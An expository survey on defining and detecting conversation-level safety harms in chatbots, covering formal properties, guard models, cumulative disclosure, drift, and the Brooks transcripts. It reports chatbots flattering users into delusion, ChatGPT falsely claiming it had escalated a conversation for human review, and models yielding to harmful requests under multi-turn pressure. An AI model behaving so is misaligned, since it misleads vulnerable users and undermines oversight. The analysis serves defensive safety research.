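# Safety properties of whole conversations: how to state them, check them and train for them

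## Conversations, turns and properties of the whole

A conversation-level safety property is a requirement on the dialogue between a person and an AI system, and whether the dialogue meets it depends on several exchanges together. Most chatbot safety checks label a single message, or a message and its reply, as acceptable or not. This works well enough for a request for bomb-making instructions, but less well when a user comes to believe over fifty exchanges that he has overturned modern physics, or when another gives away her identity one fact at a time.

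Such harms have already led to lawsuits. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions these suits and analyses 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Work on the problem borrows from content moderation, from research on dialogue systems and from formal methods, the branch of computer science that checks systems against exact specifications. These fields use different words for the same things, so this section starts by defining terms.

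### Terms

A turn is one user message together with the AI assistant's reply to it. A transcript is the record of all of a conversation's turns in order. In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) write it as ⟨u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂, …, uₙ, mₙ⟩, where uᵢ is the i-th user message and mᵢ is the model's answer. They write hᵢ for the transcript up to and including turn i, which is called a prefix. A safeguard that runs during the conversation can use only the prefix available at that moment, while a researcher with stored logs can use the whole transcript. Some researchers count messages instead of turns. The median conversation in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied had 14 messages, or about seven turns.

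A session is one conversation, from start to end. Memory across sessions is whatever passes from one to the next. The developer may supply it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. Users sometimes supply it themselves. One person in the study by Moore and colleagues had the chatbot write a ritual message meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into a series of new conversations.

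A guard model is a language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories; Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are two that anyone can download. A guard model that reads a single message or exchange is a per-turn classifier. Several moderation systems now also read earlier parts of the conversation (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*), so not every guard model is a per-turn classifier. A judge is a person or model that grades a transcript against a written standard. A judge may also see only part of a conversation; the language model that annotated the delusion logs saw only each target message and the three messages before it. A preference model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and developers use its scores as a reward when they train the assistant.

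### Properties as sets of transcripts

Formal methods usually define a property as the set of all runs, or traces, that satisfy it, as *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes. For a chatbot, a trace is a transcript. The property "the assistant never gives out a home address" is therefore the set of all possible transcripts in which no reply contains a home address. A chatbot has this property if every transcript it can produce is in that set.

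A property P is turn-decomposable if there is a fixed set G of acceptable turns such that a transcript belongs to P exactly when all its turns belong to G. The home-address rule is turn-decomposable because G can be the set of turns whose reply contains no address. A property is conversation-level if no such G exists. In that case, no test of single turns, even a perfect one, could give the right verdict on every transcript, so the definition doesn't depend on how good today's classifiers are.

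Turn-decomposable properties obey three rules. Reordering the turns of an acceptable transcript leaves it acceptable, deleting turns leaves it acceptable, and joining two acceptable transcripts end to end gives an acceptable one. A property that breaks any of these rules is therefore conversation-level. Conversely, a property is turn-decomposable if it obeys the deletion and joining rules and allows at least one transcript. The deletion rule implies that each turn of an acceptable transcript is acceptable as a one-turn transcript, and the joining rule implies that any sequence of such turns is acceptable.

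Whether a safety property can be checked turn by turn depends on how the conversation is divided into turns. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) collected about 11,000 pairs of a context and a reply in which the reply looks harmless alone, and annotators judged whether it was safe given the context. Its standard example is "I think so", which is harmless alone but not as an answer to a racist generalisation. A classifier that reads only the reply cannot tell the difference. But the context in these examples is a single user message, so the message and reply fit inside one turn, and a classifier that reads both has all the information it needs. Much of what the older literature calls context-sensitive is therefore turn-decomposable in the sense used here.

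### Five ways a harm can span several turns

The most familiar case is harm that depends on context. For example, a user mentions that she is recovering from anorexia. Three turns later she asks for a meal plan of 800 calories a day, and the assistant writes one. Neither turn is objectionable without the other (a doctor might ask for the same plan for a patient). OpenAI describes the same problem in crisis conversations, where an ordinary-looking request means something different after earlier signs of distress. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gives an example from messages between people, where "don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming from an unknown adult but innocent from an older brother planning a surprise present.

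With a running total, the harm comes from the amount accumulated across turns, not from one turn changing the meaning of another. Suppose a betting account has a daily deposit limit of £100 and its assistant accepts £40 in each of three turns. Each deposit is within the limit, but the day's total is £120.

A conversation can be unsafe solely because of the order of its turns. Suppose an assistant moves a user's savings into a fund, and in the next turn, when the user asks about the terms, explains that the money is locked in for ten years. If the same two turns had come in the opposite order, the user would have made an informed choice. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, exists largely to express requirements such as explaining the terms before moving the money.

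Harm to the user is harder to define because it happens outside the transcript. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and the assistant comforts her. She replies that talking here is easier than phoning, then says goodnight. A user who wrote this might phone her sister the next morning or never phone her again, and the transcript would be the same in both cases. A property defined over transcripts cannot distinguish these outcomes, so it can only be a proxy for harm to the user.

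Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran into this difficulty when they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude to find out how often it left people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions out of line with their own values. Users rarely state their values in a chat, so the study mostly measured the potential for such an outcome. It counted an outcome as actual only when the user wrote something that indicated it, such as an expression of regret or an account of acting on a false belief. By that standard, 0.048% of conversations showed an actual distortion of belief and 0.018% an actual distortion of action. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice have no particular reason to return and say so.

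Current labels help little with this kind of harm. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 17 published lists of harm categories, including those behind several guard models and child-safety benchmarks. Of the 144 categories with classifiable definitions, 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe the user's intent, and only 15 describe the user's own condition or the effect on the user. Giving a guard model the full transcript would not by itself solve this problem, because the model would still have few categories for labeling this kind of harm.

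Patterns across conversations take two forms that need different treatment. In the first, a single user's sessions need to be read together. For example, a man writes on Monday that a colleague has ruined his life and will be sorry, and on Thursday, in a new chat, he asks when the office car park empties. Joining his sessions into one long transcript turns the problem back into harm in context. The second form requires comparing conversations. Suppose an assistant advises women to ask for lower starting salaries than equally qualified men. Each conversation is unremarkable on its own, and joining them doesn't help, because the wrong lies in the difference between them. In formal methods, a requirement of this kind is called a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of traces, while *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) defines a hyperproperty as a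 set of sets of traces. A checker generally needs more than one trace to decide a hyperproperty.

### Shuffling turns and deleting them

Two simple experiments help identify which kind of harm is present. Each involves altering a transcript with a known verdict and judging it again.

The shuffle test rearranges the turns. If the verdict changes, order matters and the property is not turn-decomposable. Language theory calls properties that always pass commutative. *Idefix-Closed Languages and Their Application in Contextual Grammars* (2025) defines a set of words as commutative if it contains every rearrangement of each of its members. Shuffling changes the verdict in the savings example. It usually does so for harm in context too, since an assistant that wrote the meal plan before hearing about the anorexia did nothing careless in that turn. The test cannot show that running totals are not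 turn-decomposable, because £40 three times is £120 in any order.

When a transcript is shuffled, each user message has to move together with its reply. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), a study of training data, disturbs the order by swapping whole question-answer pairs or blocks of them, and treats separating questions from their answers as a different and harsher kind of damage. Even whole turns can stop making sense when they move. In a sample conversation from Burden and colleagues, the user asks for the capital of France and then "What is its population?", which means nothing if it comes first. A judge might mark a shuffled transcript down merely for being incoherent. Shuffling some harmless transcripts as well shows roughly how often that happens.

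The deletion test removes one turn at a time. If a transcript violates a turn-decomposable property, some turn must fail the fixed test. Removing any other turn leaves the failing one in place, so at most one deletion can repair the transcript. If two different deletions each repair it, the harm depended on both turns. In the deposits example, removing any one of the three deposits reduces the total to £80. In the meal plan example, removing either the request or the earlier disclosure removes the harm.

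The deletion test can mislead when a harm depends on the order of turns. In the savings example, removing the transfer repairs the transcript, but removing the late explanation doesn't, because the transfer then has no explanation at all. The test gives the same result as it would if the transfer were a bad turn in its own right. Running the test on the acceptable version as well resolves this. In that version the explanation comes first, and removing it creates a violation, which can never happen with a turn-decomposable property.

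Redundancy causes a different failure. Five deposits of £40 total £200, and deleting any one of them still leaves the total over the limit. *TPBench* (2026) documents the same effect in dialogues where a user changes a requirement partway through and later turns repeat the new value. Deleting only the turn with the change lowered a model's accuracy about the final value by 41.0 percentage points on one collection of dialogues and 16.4 on another. Deleting every turn that carried the new value left accuracy at 7% or less on both, while deleting comparable but irrelevant turns left it near 65% or above. The sound procedure is to keep deleting as long as the violation remains. In the deposit example, this leaves three deposits, and deleting any one of those would bring the total under the limit.

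These smallest violating transcripts correspond to what *Geometric grid classes of permutations* (2011) calls a basis, the minimal words outside a set that is closed under deletion. The paper cites a theorem of Higman that the basis is finite whenever the alphabet is finite. The set of transcripts that respect a betting limit is closed under deletion, so once an analyst has reduced each turn to one of finitely many types, a finite list of minimal violations describes the limit completely. For a turn-decomposable property, every entry in the list is one turn long.

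Both tests edit the record of a conversation, and they can establish whether a chosen marker, such as an expression of regret, depends on more than one turn. They do not detect harm to the user, since people with identical records may have fared differently. Testing for patterns across conversations requires the same edits, applied to whole conversations instead of turns. Thursday's question about the car park becomes ordinary if Monday's session is deleted, and if all the conversations with men are deleted, there is nothing to compare the advice given to women with.

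If an automated judge gives a shuffled transcript the same grade as the original, order may be irrelevant to the property, or the judge may be ignoring order. An unchanged grade is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, shuffled, reversed, dropped and truncated the histories given to small dialogue models and measured how much worse the models then predicted the next reply. Often they did hardly any worse. On one set of everyday conversations, shuffling raised a transformer's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.73 by only 0.82. The order of those conversations surely carried some information that the model was not using. Current models are very different, but the same doubt applies to any automated judge.

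Deletion is also easily confused with a test of what caused a failure. Deletion tests whether the verdict still stands when one part of the record is removed and the rest is held fixed. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what the model would have gone on to do. Its method, Turn Surgery, replaces one of the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replays the user's recorded messages and has the model write its later replies afresh. Among 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the final result, though on average replacement made no difference at more than half of the positions. This method comes closer to finding what went wrong, but it assumes that the user would have sent the same messages after a different reply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real user might have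 written something different.

### Three hard cases

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but break its own rules many messages later. Because the conversation's length causes this failure, preventing it requires studying long conversations. But the bad answer is recognizably harmful even without the rest of the conversation. "No reply gives self-harm instructions" is therefore turn-decomposable however long the chat, and a competent per-turn classifier can enforce it.

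A good tutor presents the opposite difficulty. Over twenty turns, a student gives up the belief that heavier objects fall faster because the tutor has walked her through the reasons. Only the whole transcript shows how far her view has moved. "The user's belief at the end matches the belief at the start" is therefore a conversation-level property, but it would be foolish to enforce it. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from mere change in behaviour, from deference to someone who knows more, and from the loss of skills a person no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars once GPS is available. A usable property has to refer to what changed the belief or to whether the belief is now more accurate, and either is much harder to judge from a transcript than the size of the change.

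A model can also lose track of its task during a conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions, such as a word problem about making snowballs, and had a simulated user reveal them one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by 39% on average compared with giving the model everything at once. Newer models still have this problem. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 under the same treatment and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. Whether the last answer respects everything the user asked for is a conversation-level property by any reading of the definition. Laban and colleagues contrast this kind of test with what they call episodic tests, where turns refer to one another but an evaluator can grade each one separately.

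Most such failures, such as a wrong snowball count, are defects of quality rather than safety harms. Whether a lapse becomes a safety harm depends on what the model forgot. If the user mentions a nut allergy in the first turn and the model gives them a recipe with almonds in the eighth, the same kind of lapse has produced a harm in context.

### Three running examples

Three invented users will serve to compare methods. Each has a counterpart in the research.

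The first user asks a question about gravity and adds an idea of his own, which the assistant calls promising. When he expands the idea, the assistant calls it original. By the fortieth turn he is drafting a letter to a physics institute. Nine of the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied contained pseudoscientific theories, including faster-than-light travel, and 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation. This case involves both harm in the user and harm in context, because each reply endorses a claim that earlier replies helped to inflate. Checking every reply for truth might not prevent this. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that states only facts, but selects the ones that agree with the user, can still lead an ideally rational person into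 delusion.

The second user asks what to do before every decision: whether to answer a text message, which flat to view, whether to go to a friend's birthday. Each request is ordinary, and so is a sensible answer to it. Sharma and colleagues grade this behaviour by frequency and breadth. An occasional "should I send this now?" counts as mild, a regular habit of asking "what should I do" as moderate, and handing over many decisions in many areas of life as severe. One turn is not enough to assign a grade. The delegated decisions resemble a running total, but the total is only a sign of harm. The harm, if there is any, is to the user's own judgement.

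The third user reveals her birth date on Monday when she asks for a horoscope, her sex on Wednesday when she asks about iron supplements, and her occupation on Friday when she asks for help with a cover letter. She never gives her name, but in a small town the three facts may fit only one person. Mishra and colleagues use the term "aggregation leakage" for the same mechanism when a user collects harmless details about somebody else until they are enough to identify or target that person. The risk to the third user depends largely on memory across sessions. If the system keeps nothing and nobody can join the three logs, the facts can't be combined.

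## Why judging each turn separately misses some harms

A per-turn classifier can judge every turn sensibly and still miss the harm to the third user, who gives away her identity one fact at a time. Suppose, for simplicity, that her birth date and occupation together identify her. In one conversation she gives her birth date to get a horoscope (turn a) and then asks how to cook rice (turn b). In another she asks how to remove a wine stain (turn c) and then gives her occupation to get help with a cover letter (turn d). Neither conversation identifies her, but a conversation made of turn a followed by turn d would.

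No per-turn test can get all of these conversations right. Suppose a test judges each turn on its own and passes a conversation exactly when all its turns pass. Suppose also that (a, b) and (c, d) are safe, but (a, d) is not. To pass both safe conversations, the test must pass a and d, so it also passes (a, d). In general, if a turn-decomposable property holds for (a, b) and (c, d), it must also hold for (a, d). Cumulative disclosure breaks this rule, so it is not turn-decomposable.

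A careful human moderator who received each turn on a separate sheet of paper would face the same problem. Numbering the sheets wouldn't help, because turns a and d have the same positions in the harmful conversation as in the harmless ones. Letting the classifier decide partly at random doesn't help much either. If it flags each of the two harmless conversations at most 1% of the time, it flags turns a and d at most 1% of the time each, so it flags the harmful conversation at most 2% of the time.

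This idea is stricter than the one Mishra and colleagues use. They count a session as accumulated risk if it violates a policy, each turn's own risk score stays below a threshold, and a score that uses the history exceeds a threshold. Whether a session qualifies therefore depends on the per-turn scorer. A better scorer would catch a plainly harmful turn that a poor one might overlook, but no per-turn scorer can catch the harm in the third user's case.

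### Lowering the threshold

Making the classifier sensitive enough to flag any slightly suspicious turn, such as one containing a birth date, causes false alarms. Rejecting turn a, for example, also rejects the harmless conversation about the horoscope and the rice. These false alarms add up quickly in longer conversations.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless turn with probability p, and its errors on different turns are independent. It then flags a harmless conversation of n turns with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, it flags about 7% of harmless seven-turn conversations, 39% of 50-turn conversations and 87% of 200-turn conversations. To flag only 1% of harmless 50-turn conversations, it could wrongly flag only about one turn in 5,000.

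Real errors cluster in particular conversations rather than occurring independently. A nurse's questions about overdoses might trigger a classifier twenty times in one conversation, while most other conversations never trigger it. With the same average error rate of 1% per turn, the share of harmless 50-turn conversations flagged at least once could be anywhere from 1%, if the errors all fall in the same few conversations, to 50%, if no conversation contains more than one. Clustering therefore reduces the number of people affected, but each of them gets more false alarms.

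The problem has occurred in practice. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe classifiers for emotional content that OpenAI built for a joint study with the MIT Media Lab. The standard version marks a conversation if any single message triggers a classifier, and they acknowledge that this can make false positives more likely in long conversations.

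A lower threshold would be worth the extra false alarms if it caught many more harmful conversations, but for cumulative disclosure it may not. If each turn of a harmful conversation, judged alone, looks just like a turn of a harmless conversation of the same length, and errors are independent across turns, then any threshold flags both kinds of conversation equally often.

### Giving the classifier the whole conversation

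A more serious objection is that a classifier doesn't have to judge each turn by itself. If it reads the conversation so far, it can accept turn d after the wine stain and reject it after the birth date. This removes the logical barrier completely, since any property of a transcript is a function of its text. Whether actual classifiers do well with the extra text has to be tested.

A classifier that reads only the latest k turns can also miss the harm. If k or more turns of small talk separate the birth date from the occupation, no stretch of k turns contains both facts. Each stretch could also have come from a harmless conversation with only one of them, so the recombination argument applies again. Any fixed window can fail this way, though longer windows fail less often.

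Few studies compare the same detector with and without conversation history. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested one on attacks that spread a request across several user messages and disguised it by substituting words. Their detector turns text into a list of numbers and checks whether that list is closer to those of typical harmful examples or typical harmless ones. They ran it after every turn, in one test on the current user message alone and in another on all the user messages so far, and counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged any turn. With the history, accuracy rose from 77% to 89%, the share of harmless conversations flagged fell from 51% to 22%, and the share of attacks missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%.

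This is good evidence that history helps, with some reservations. Qiu and Li chose the detector's threshold using complete, one-message versions of the requests. An accumulated history resembles those more than a single message does, so some of the gain may come from that resemblance. About half of the harmless conversations deliberately included harmful or toxic vocabulary, so the false-positive rates are probably higher than ordinary users would experience. A second classifier, which used the same numerical representation but a different decision rule, flagged every conversation with or without the history because its threshold was wrong for the task.

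The results that Mishra and colleagues report are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the comparison changes the detector as well as the input. They scored detectors by the chance that a random harmful conversation ranks above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On their synthetic eight-turn conversations, two guard models and a general language model scored about 1.0 when they read full transcripts, while the highest single-turn value of a topic-drift measure scored only 0.553. But topic drift is a much cruder signal than a guard model's judgement. To show how much the history contributed, the guard models would have to judge isolated turns too.

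On human-written attacks, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997, although both read the full transcripts. Even the high score may partly reflect differences between datasets, because the attacks came from one collection and the harmless conversations from another. Conversation length can also reveal the label. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an existing test set, every harmful session had three user turns and every harmless session had one. Only a detector with access to the history can count those turns, and counting them is enough for a perfect score.

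Access to the history also doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize harm that develops over several turns. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, presented 132 malicious goals to assistants either in a single request or through a simulated user who worked toward the goal over several turns. GPT-5-mini's harm score rose from 0% with single requests to 14.4% with the simulated user, and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 9.9% to 86.4%. The assistants could read the whole conversation in both settings, but they are not guard models. The test also doesn't isolate conversation-level harm. In one example, the user's final request is for ways to use an invented teenage friend to introduce drugs to a target, which a per-turn classifier should catch.

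A classifier can also read a whole conversation and still judge only one message. *LLaVAShield* (2025), a study of dialogues that include images, explains that Llama Guard 4 judges only the speaker of the final turn. The researchers had to run it twice on each conversation, once with the last reply removed, to judge both speakers. The OpenAI classifiers for single messages are similarly instructed to use earlier messages only as context for labelling the last one. This is enough to recognise a dangerous meal plan after a user has mentioned anorexia. It is less suited to the first user, whose fortieth compliment from the assistant may look no worse than the third.

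A check can cover the whole conversation instead of a single turn. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a language model that reads the dialogue so far after each message and decides whether it has become parasocial, meaning that the user relates to the chatbot as if it were a friend or partner. Training a dedicated classifier to do this would require labels for the user's condition, and Egal and Taskin found few.

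Long inputs also take more computation to process. A guard model that rereads the whole conversation after every turn processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns over a 50-turn conversation, instead of 50. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) compressed each training conversation into one short prompt. For 779 conversations averaging 10.6 turns, this cut the training data from 15.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with full histories to 169,000. The best model trained this way caught 93.8% of attacks in a test, reading 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231.

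That recall is impressive but hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, since the second classifier in Qiu and Li's experiment caught every attack by flagging everything. A summary of 173 tokens, or roughly 130 words, may preserve what an attacker asked for, but it would lose most of the praise that inflated the first user's theory.

Cost seems to be less of an obstacle when the analysis can wait until a conversation is over. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, using a version of their classifiers that reads a whole conversation in one query. According to Mishra and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini can judge an eight-turn session for about $0.0003, which comes to about $300 for a million sessions. They considered this too expensive for routine use, but the delay of one to three seconds and the need to send transcripts to another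 company look like the bigger problems.

Reviewing each conversation separately, even without error, misses harms spread over several sessions, such as the third user's disclosures on different days. Phang and colleagues note that harm from repeated use "may not be discernible from interactions with the model alone". They therefore also surveyed users and ran a 28-day trial that used questionnaires to measure outcomes such as loneliness.

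### Adding up signals from single turns

A system can also keep its per-turn classifier but stop assuming that a conversation passes whenever all its turns pass. It could score each turn, add the scores, and raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit. This handles the betting account from earlier. It can also handle the third user if the classifier gives points for identifying facts. For example, turns a and d might score one point each, with the alarm set at two.

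But adding up the scores of individual turns can also fail. Suppose one user mentions a nut allergy and the assistant later suggests prawn curry, while another user mentions a shellfish allergy and the assistant later suggests almond cake. Both conversations are safe, but if the suggestions were swapped, both would be dangerous. The safe pair and the dangerous pair contain the same four turns, so both pairs have the same total score. If both dangerous conversations reach the limit, at least one of the safe ones must reach it too. No choice of scores avoids this, because the danger of each suggestion depends on which allergy the user mentioned.

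A plain total also ignores the order of the turns, while a trend takes it into account. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes searching for conversations in which sentiment gets worse over time. These were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of these would. A worsening trend is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to inspect, as OpenAI does, but it would be a poor reason to interrupt a user.

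Adding up per-turn results works best when the harm comes from repeating something a classifier can recognise each time. Flattery is a good candidate, and one unusually long set of transcripts gives some idea of how well this method might work for it.

### The Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT. The exchange ran to over a million words and took over 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). As in the first running example, Brooks came to believe that he had made a great discovery, in his case a mathematical formula, and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next.

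Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in them. The tools come from a set that OpenAI and MIT had released that March. The first version of the set has 25 prompts, each asking a language model one question about emotional content. Five check whole conversations for broad themes such as loneliness or possible dependence. If a relevant theme appears, narrower prompts check single messages or exchanges for signs such as a pet name. Phang and colleagues validated each of these classifiers on a small set of internal examples and intended the results as descriptive statistics, not precise judgements of individual conversations.

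Zeff (2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*) reports that in one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Using different labels, Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages in their logs.

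These rates are high, but they come from people already known to have suffered harm. To set an alarm, an operator would also need the rate in ordinary conversations. Suppose the agreement classifier marks 85% of replies in a delusional conversation and 30% in a normal one. Over 100 replies, that gives about 85 marks against 30, and an alarm at 60 marks would separate the two kinds almost perfectly if the marks were independent. An alarm at the first mark would go off in practically every conversation of either kind. But if the normal rate were 80%, the counts would overlap heavily and would do little to distinguish the two kinds. The normal rate could be that high, because an assistant helping with spreadsheets also agrees with its user most of the time. A sample of 200 messages from one man's transcripts can't show which normal rate is closer to the truth, or how early an alarm would have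 sounded.

Even so, the evidence points more to a lack of action than to a lack of detection. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the excessive validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The flags he reports came from running the classifiers afterwards, and Zeff notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI applied any such classifiers to ChatGPT conversations at the time, so there may have been no live signal to disconnect. Either way, a tool that could recognise the pattern message by message already existed, and OpenAI does not appear to have used its output to make a decision about the conversation as a whole. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, quotes Adler's conclusion that "the concerning signs were there" for anyone at OpenAI who had used the tools. OpenAI told Nolan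 that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the system's responses to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions.

Brooks's attempts to report the problem support the same reading. ChatGPT claimed that it had escalated the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it had no ability to do so. Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff, described severe psychological effects and offered his full transcripts. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the report to go to the safety or legal team, but received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He then sent files of excerpts and, according to Adler, still saw no sign that anyone with the power to change the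 system had read them.

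## Drift in the model's behaviour and in the user's beliefs

Drift is gradual movement, over many turns, away from a stated reference point. Either the user or the model can drift. Brooks finished his three weeks with ChatGPT holding a belief he had not held at the start, and an assistant that refuses a dangerous request in its first reply may grant it in its fiftieth. The same transcript can show different amounts of drift depending on which of the three obvious reference points is used.

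### Three reference points

In the first running example, the assistant calls the user's idea about gravity promising. Suppose its fortieth reply calls the same idea a breakthrough.

The simplest reference point for measuring drift is the first turn, and the comparison needs only the transcript. By this measure, the assistant has moved a long way. But an assistant that called the idea a breakthrough from the first turn onward would show no drift. The measure also counts changes that nobody objects to, such as a move from discussing gravity to formatting a letter.

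Drift can also be measured against the reply the model would give to the same request in a fresh conversation. A tester pastes the fortieth message into a new chat and compares the two replies to see how the previous 39 turns changed the model's behaviour. Many late messages make no sense alone, so the tester has to add a summary, and a summary of an inflated theory keeps some of the inflation. The comparison would also count a reply as drift when earlier context had improved it. In OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries, the notes that carry earlier warning signs forward, safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

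A fixed written standard, such as "the assistant does not call an untested theory a discovery", avoids both problems. A judge grades every reply against it. If the standard is accuracy, this is also the only one of the three options that works well for the user's beliefs, since there is no fresh copy of the user to compare him with. However, somebody has to write the standard, and the quality of the grades depends on the judge. A failing grade in turn 40 also doesn't show whether the earlier turns caused the failure, whereas a comparison with a fresh conversation would.

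### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

A monitor that compares each turn only with the one before it can miss gradual drift. Suppose a judge scores how strongly each reply endorses the user's theory, from 0 to 100, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score rises by more than 3 points from one turn to the next. A score that starts at 10 and rises by 2 points a turn reaches 88 in the fortieth turn without setting off the alarm.

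A limit of δ per step allows a total movement of (n − 1)δ over n turns, so the guarantee weakens as the conversation grows. To hold the total to 10 points over forty turns, the limit would have to be about 0.26 points per step. A judge is unlikely to grade that finely, and such a tight limit would set off the alarm whenever the conversation changed subject.

Measuring each turn's change from the first turn solves this. With a limit of 30 points from the start, the same conversation sets off the alarm at turn 17. Adding up the sizes of all the steps is not equivalent. If a score alternately rises and falls by 2 points, its steps add up to 78 points by turn 40, but the score is only 2 points from where it began.

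### Safety under sustained pressure

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured a decline like the one OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, though under deliberate pressure and not in ChatGPT.

The experiment used three models that anyone can download. One copy of each model played the assistant, and another copy, instructed to be a persistent user, pursued a single harmful aim for the whole conversation. The aim was to get either specialised medical advice, such as dosing, that ought to come from a professional, or information about building a weapon. The simulated user did not rely on coded text or similar jailbreak tricks. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

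For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives at every message and followed all of them. Each tree had 2,048 complete paths, and they grew ten trees for each model and aim. Following every branch becomes impossible in longer conversations, so for those they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and aim. Their longest conversations have a "depth" of 101 messages, the last of which is the assistant's 51st reply.

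| Model | Aim | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each fall had happened by the sixth reply. A six-turn test would therefore have revealed most of the problem, but the usual one-turn test would have missed it.

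As the assistant's replies became less safe, the same classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe. After roughly the first twenty turns, about half or more of the user's messages had that label. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further concessions more likely. This is plausible, but they also point out that a message labelled safe can still pursue the harmful aim. For example, "And what comes after that?" seems harmless by itself. Length, repetition and earlier concessions increased together in this experiment. To separate their effects, someone would have to replace the early concessions with refusals and see whether the later replies became safer.

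The study used only two prompts and one automated judge, so it shows that such a decline can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is. The medical figures need particular caution, because a reply about dosing that a classifier labels unsafe may be harmless to a nurse. A per-turn check can detect these failures, since the study found them by labelling individual replies.

### Measuring drift inside the model

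Persona drift is a change in the character a model presents, for example from a careful adviser to a devoted disciple. A judge can look for it in the text. An internal measure uses the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes as it processes a conversation, and could in principle give a warning before the model writes a bad reply.

Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a measure of this general type, though for the content of replies rather than persona itself. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* derives a formula for when a model's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. They published the work in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

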